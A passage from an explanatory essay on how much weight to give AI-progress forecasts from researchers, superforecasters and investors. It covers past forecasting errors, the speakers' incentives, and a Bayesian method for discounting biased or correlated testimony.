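| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Late 2025 |

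In 2016, these researchers were too pessimistic about AI's progress in writing, programming and mathematics, and too optimistic about laundry and one video game. Most of their errors were only a few years, but they were wrong by about 25 years on the Putnam competition, even though they presumably knew more about mathematics than about laundry.

A median date means that respondents thought the event equally likely to come earlier or later, so an early arrival doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. Only a couple of dozen people estimated a date for each milestone. The errors on essays, code and mathematics are also less independent than they look, because all three depended on language models improving faster than expected. Still, nothing in this record suggests that researchers in 2016 overestimated how fast AI would progress at intellectual tasks.

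### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI and other subjects. Its 2025 review includes four questions about AI performance by mid-2025. Three were about benchmark scores: MATH, a set of school competition problems; MMLU, the 57-subject test on which GPT-3 scored 44%; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

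| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Their general skill with probabilities did not make up for knowing less about AI. Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. They expected about 13%, but the best score was 50%.

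Four questions are not much evidence, particularly since better reasoning in language models affected all of them. Across all resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. They also overestimated progress in at least one technology, expecting hydrogen made with clean electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

The institute's newer expert panel, LEAP, should eventually provide a better comparison, but most of its questions concern 2027 or later. Critics have also found problems with one of its main questions. Panelists had to choose which of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match reality in 2030. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do much of the work of a research assistant or software engineer and occasionally solve difficult problems in new ways. Panelists who expected less than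 that still had to choose "slow".

Defenders replied that the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so few of them can have thought it too ambitious. This is some evidence, but to find out how the wording affected the answers, the institute would have to ask similar people a different version of the question. Such effects can be large. In one of the institute's earlier experiments, on the risk of human extinction, changing the question's format and the examples beside it lowered the public's typical answer by a factor of about 750,000.

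The other problem was how the institute reported the results. It wrote that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for that scenario. One participating forecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute acknowledged that its summary had left out an important qualification and promised to revise it. These faults make the 23% figure hard to interpret, but they don't affect the panel's separate questions about dates.

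### What each group stands to gain

In the period that Kaplan and Schoar studied, most private equity firms charged 1.5–2.5% of a fund each year and kept 20% of the profits. At 2%, a billion-dollar fund brings in about $20 million a year regardless of its results, so a firm gains a great deal by raising another one. Firms usually raise the next fund while the current one still holds companies whose value is an estimate, and Harris and colleagues found that they avoid raising money when those interim results look weak. Public enthusiasm about AI increases the estimates and makes the next fund easier to raise.

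Investors lose money when they are wrong, while a professor who makes a bad forecast loses almost nothing. This is a reason to listen to investors, but it is weaker than it sounds because much of the money belongs to other people. An investment is also weak evidence that the investor expects the company to succeed. If a fund invests equally in twenty companies and one returns fifty times what the fund paid, the fund gets back two and a half times its money even if the other nineteen fail. An investor can therefore sensibly back a company that promises AGI while thinking it has a 5% chance of success.

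Researchers have interests too. Those at AI companies often own shares, so they gain from optimism much as investors do. Academics need grants, and a good application presents a problem as both unsolved and solvable. Someone who has spent twenty years on one method, such as symbolic reasoning or neural networks, has a reputation at stake when others assess that method. LeCun now also has a company that depends on language models being the wrong approach. People also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, so a laboratory that aims at AGI will be full of people who expect it soon, even if none of them is biased by money.

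On balance, incentives are a somewhat smaller problem with researchers than with investors, mostly because they are easier to get around. A survey can collect anonymous answers from researchers at rival companies and in universities, whose interests differ. Researchers also often publish results that others can repeat, and then their motives hardly matter. Investors' opinions mostly reach the public when investors choose to give them, and the company data behind those opinions usually stay private.

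### How far a statement should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to allow for a speaker's incentives without simply ignoring what he says. Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of $p$ before hearing someone assert it. If the speaker would assert it with probability $a$ when it is true and $b$ when it is false, the new probability is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

A listener might give even odds to the claim that AI systems will become much more general in the next two years. An investor with large AI holdings might be 80% likely to make this claim if it is true and 60% likely if it is false, because optimism helps him either way. Hearing it from him raises the listener's probability from 50% to 57%. A researcher who has tested the latest systems and has less to gain might be 70% likely to make the claim if it is true and 20% likely if it is false. Hearing it from her raises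 the listener's probability to 78%, even though she is less likely than the investor to make the claim when it is true. From the same starting odds, the size of the increase depends only on the ratio of the speaker's two probabilities, which is about 1.3 for the investor and 3.5 for the researcher.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for any real investor or researcher. Someone who distrusts a particular laboratory's staff could reasonably swap them. The example also shows that a biased speaker can be informative when he doesn't say what he usually says. The investor would stay silent with probability 0.2 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, so his silence should lower the listener's probability to 33%, a much larger change than his enthusiasm produces.

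If ten researchers like her reached the same conclusion independently, their ratios would multiply to $3.5^{10}$, or about 276,000 to one, and the listener could be almost certain. But suppose the first researcher wrote an essay, and the other nine read it and repeated its argument without checking. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so each of them has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 78%. If each of the nine did a little checking, with a ratio of 1.1, the ten together would raise the probability to about 89%.

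Real groups fall between copying and independence. Investors often join the same deals, see the same charts and own the same shares, and researchers read the same papers and use the same benchmarks. Hundreds of survey answers therefore contain far less information than hundreds of separate investigations would. People are also bad at allowing for this. Kahneman and Klein note that flimsy, repetitive evidence tends to make people overconfident because it seems consistent.

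### Capability, adoption and dates

Researchers who have tested a system are the best sources on what it can do, because they get quick feedback and others can check their work. Most investors depend on researchers or demonstrations for this information. A successful test settles that a system can do something, but researchers deserve less trust when they argue that it never will, because that claim requires knowledge of methods nobody has tried yet.

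In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that people with long experience in AI are the best source on how much remains to be done. A newcomer sees AlphaGo and thinks that human-level AI must be close, while a veteran can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than ordinary life. Veterans get better at making such lists with practice, but estimating how long it will take to remove those assumptions is a different skill, and they get almost no feedback on it. Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century, but progress in language and analogy has since been much faster than veterans estimated.

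Investors are better placed than researchers to judge commercial adoption, because they see sales, contracts and cancellations every few months, while many researchers never meet a customer. Investors are most useful when they report such figures rather than describe a vision. They are less reliable during a boom. Kaplan and Schoar found that investment firms that raised a fund in a boom year were less likely to raise another, which suggests that those funds did badly.

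Neither investors nor researchers have earned much trust in predicting when AGI will arrive, though researchers have a small advantage because they know the technical obstacles better. For predicting results on a well-defined test a year or two away, extending the trend is a good start. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which simple formulas did at least as well as experts' judgment in 128. But a formula needs many similar past cases, so it can help with benchmarks, which have thousands of scores, but not with the arrival of AGI, which has no precedent. Researchers' predicted dates also shift by decades with the wording of the question, so they can hardly have had a precise date in mind. If a listener thinks AGI by 2040 is 50% likely, one respected person's confident prediction might reasonably raise that to about 55%, a likelihood ratio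 of 1.2.
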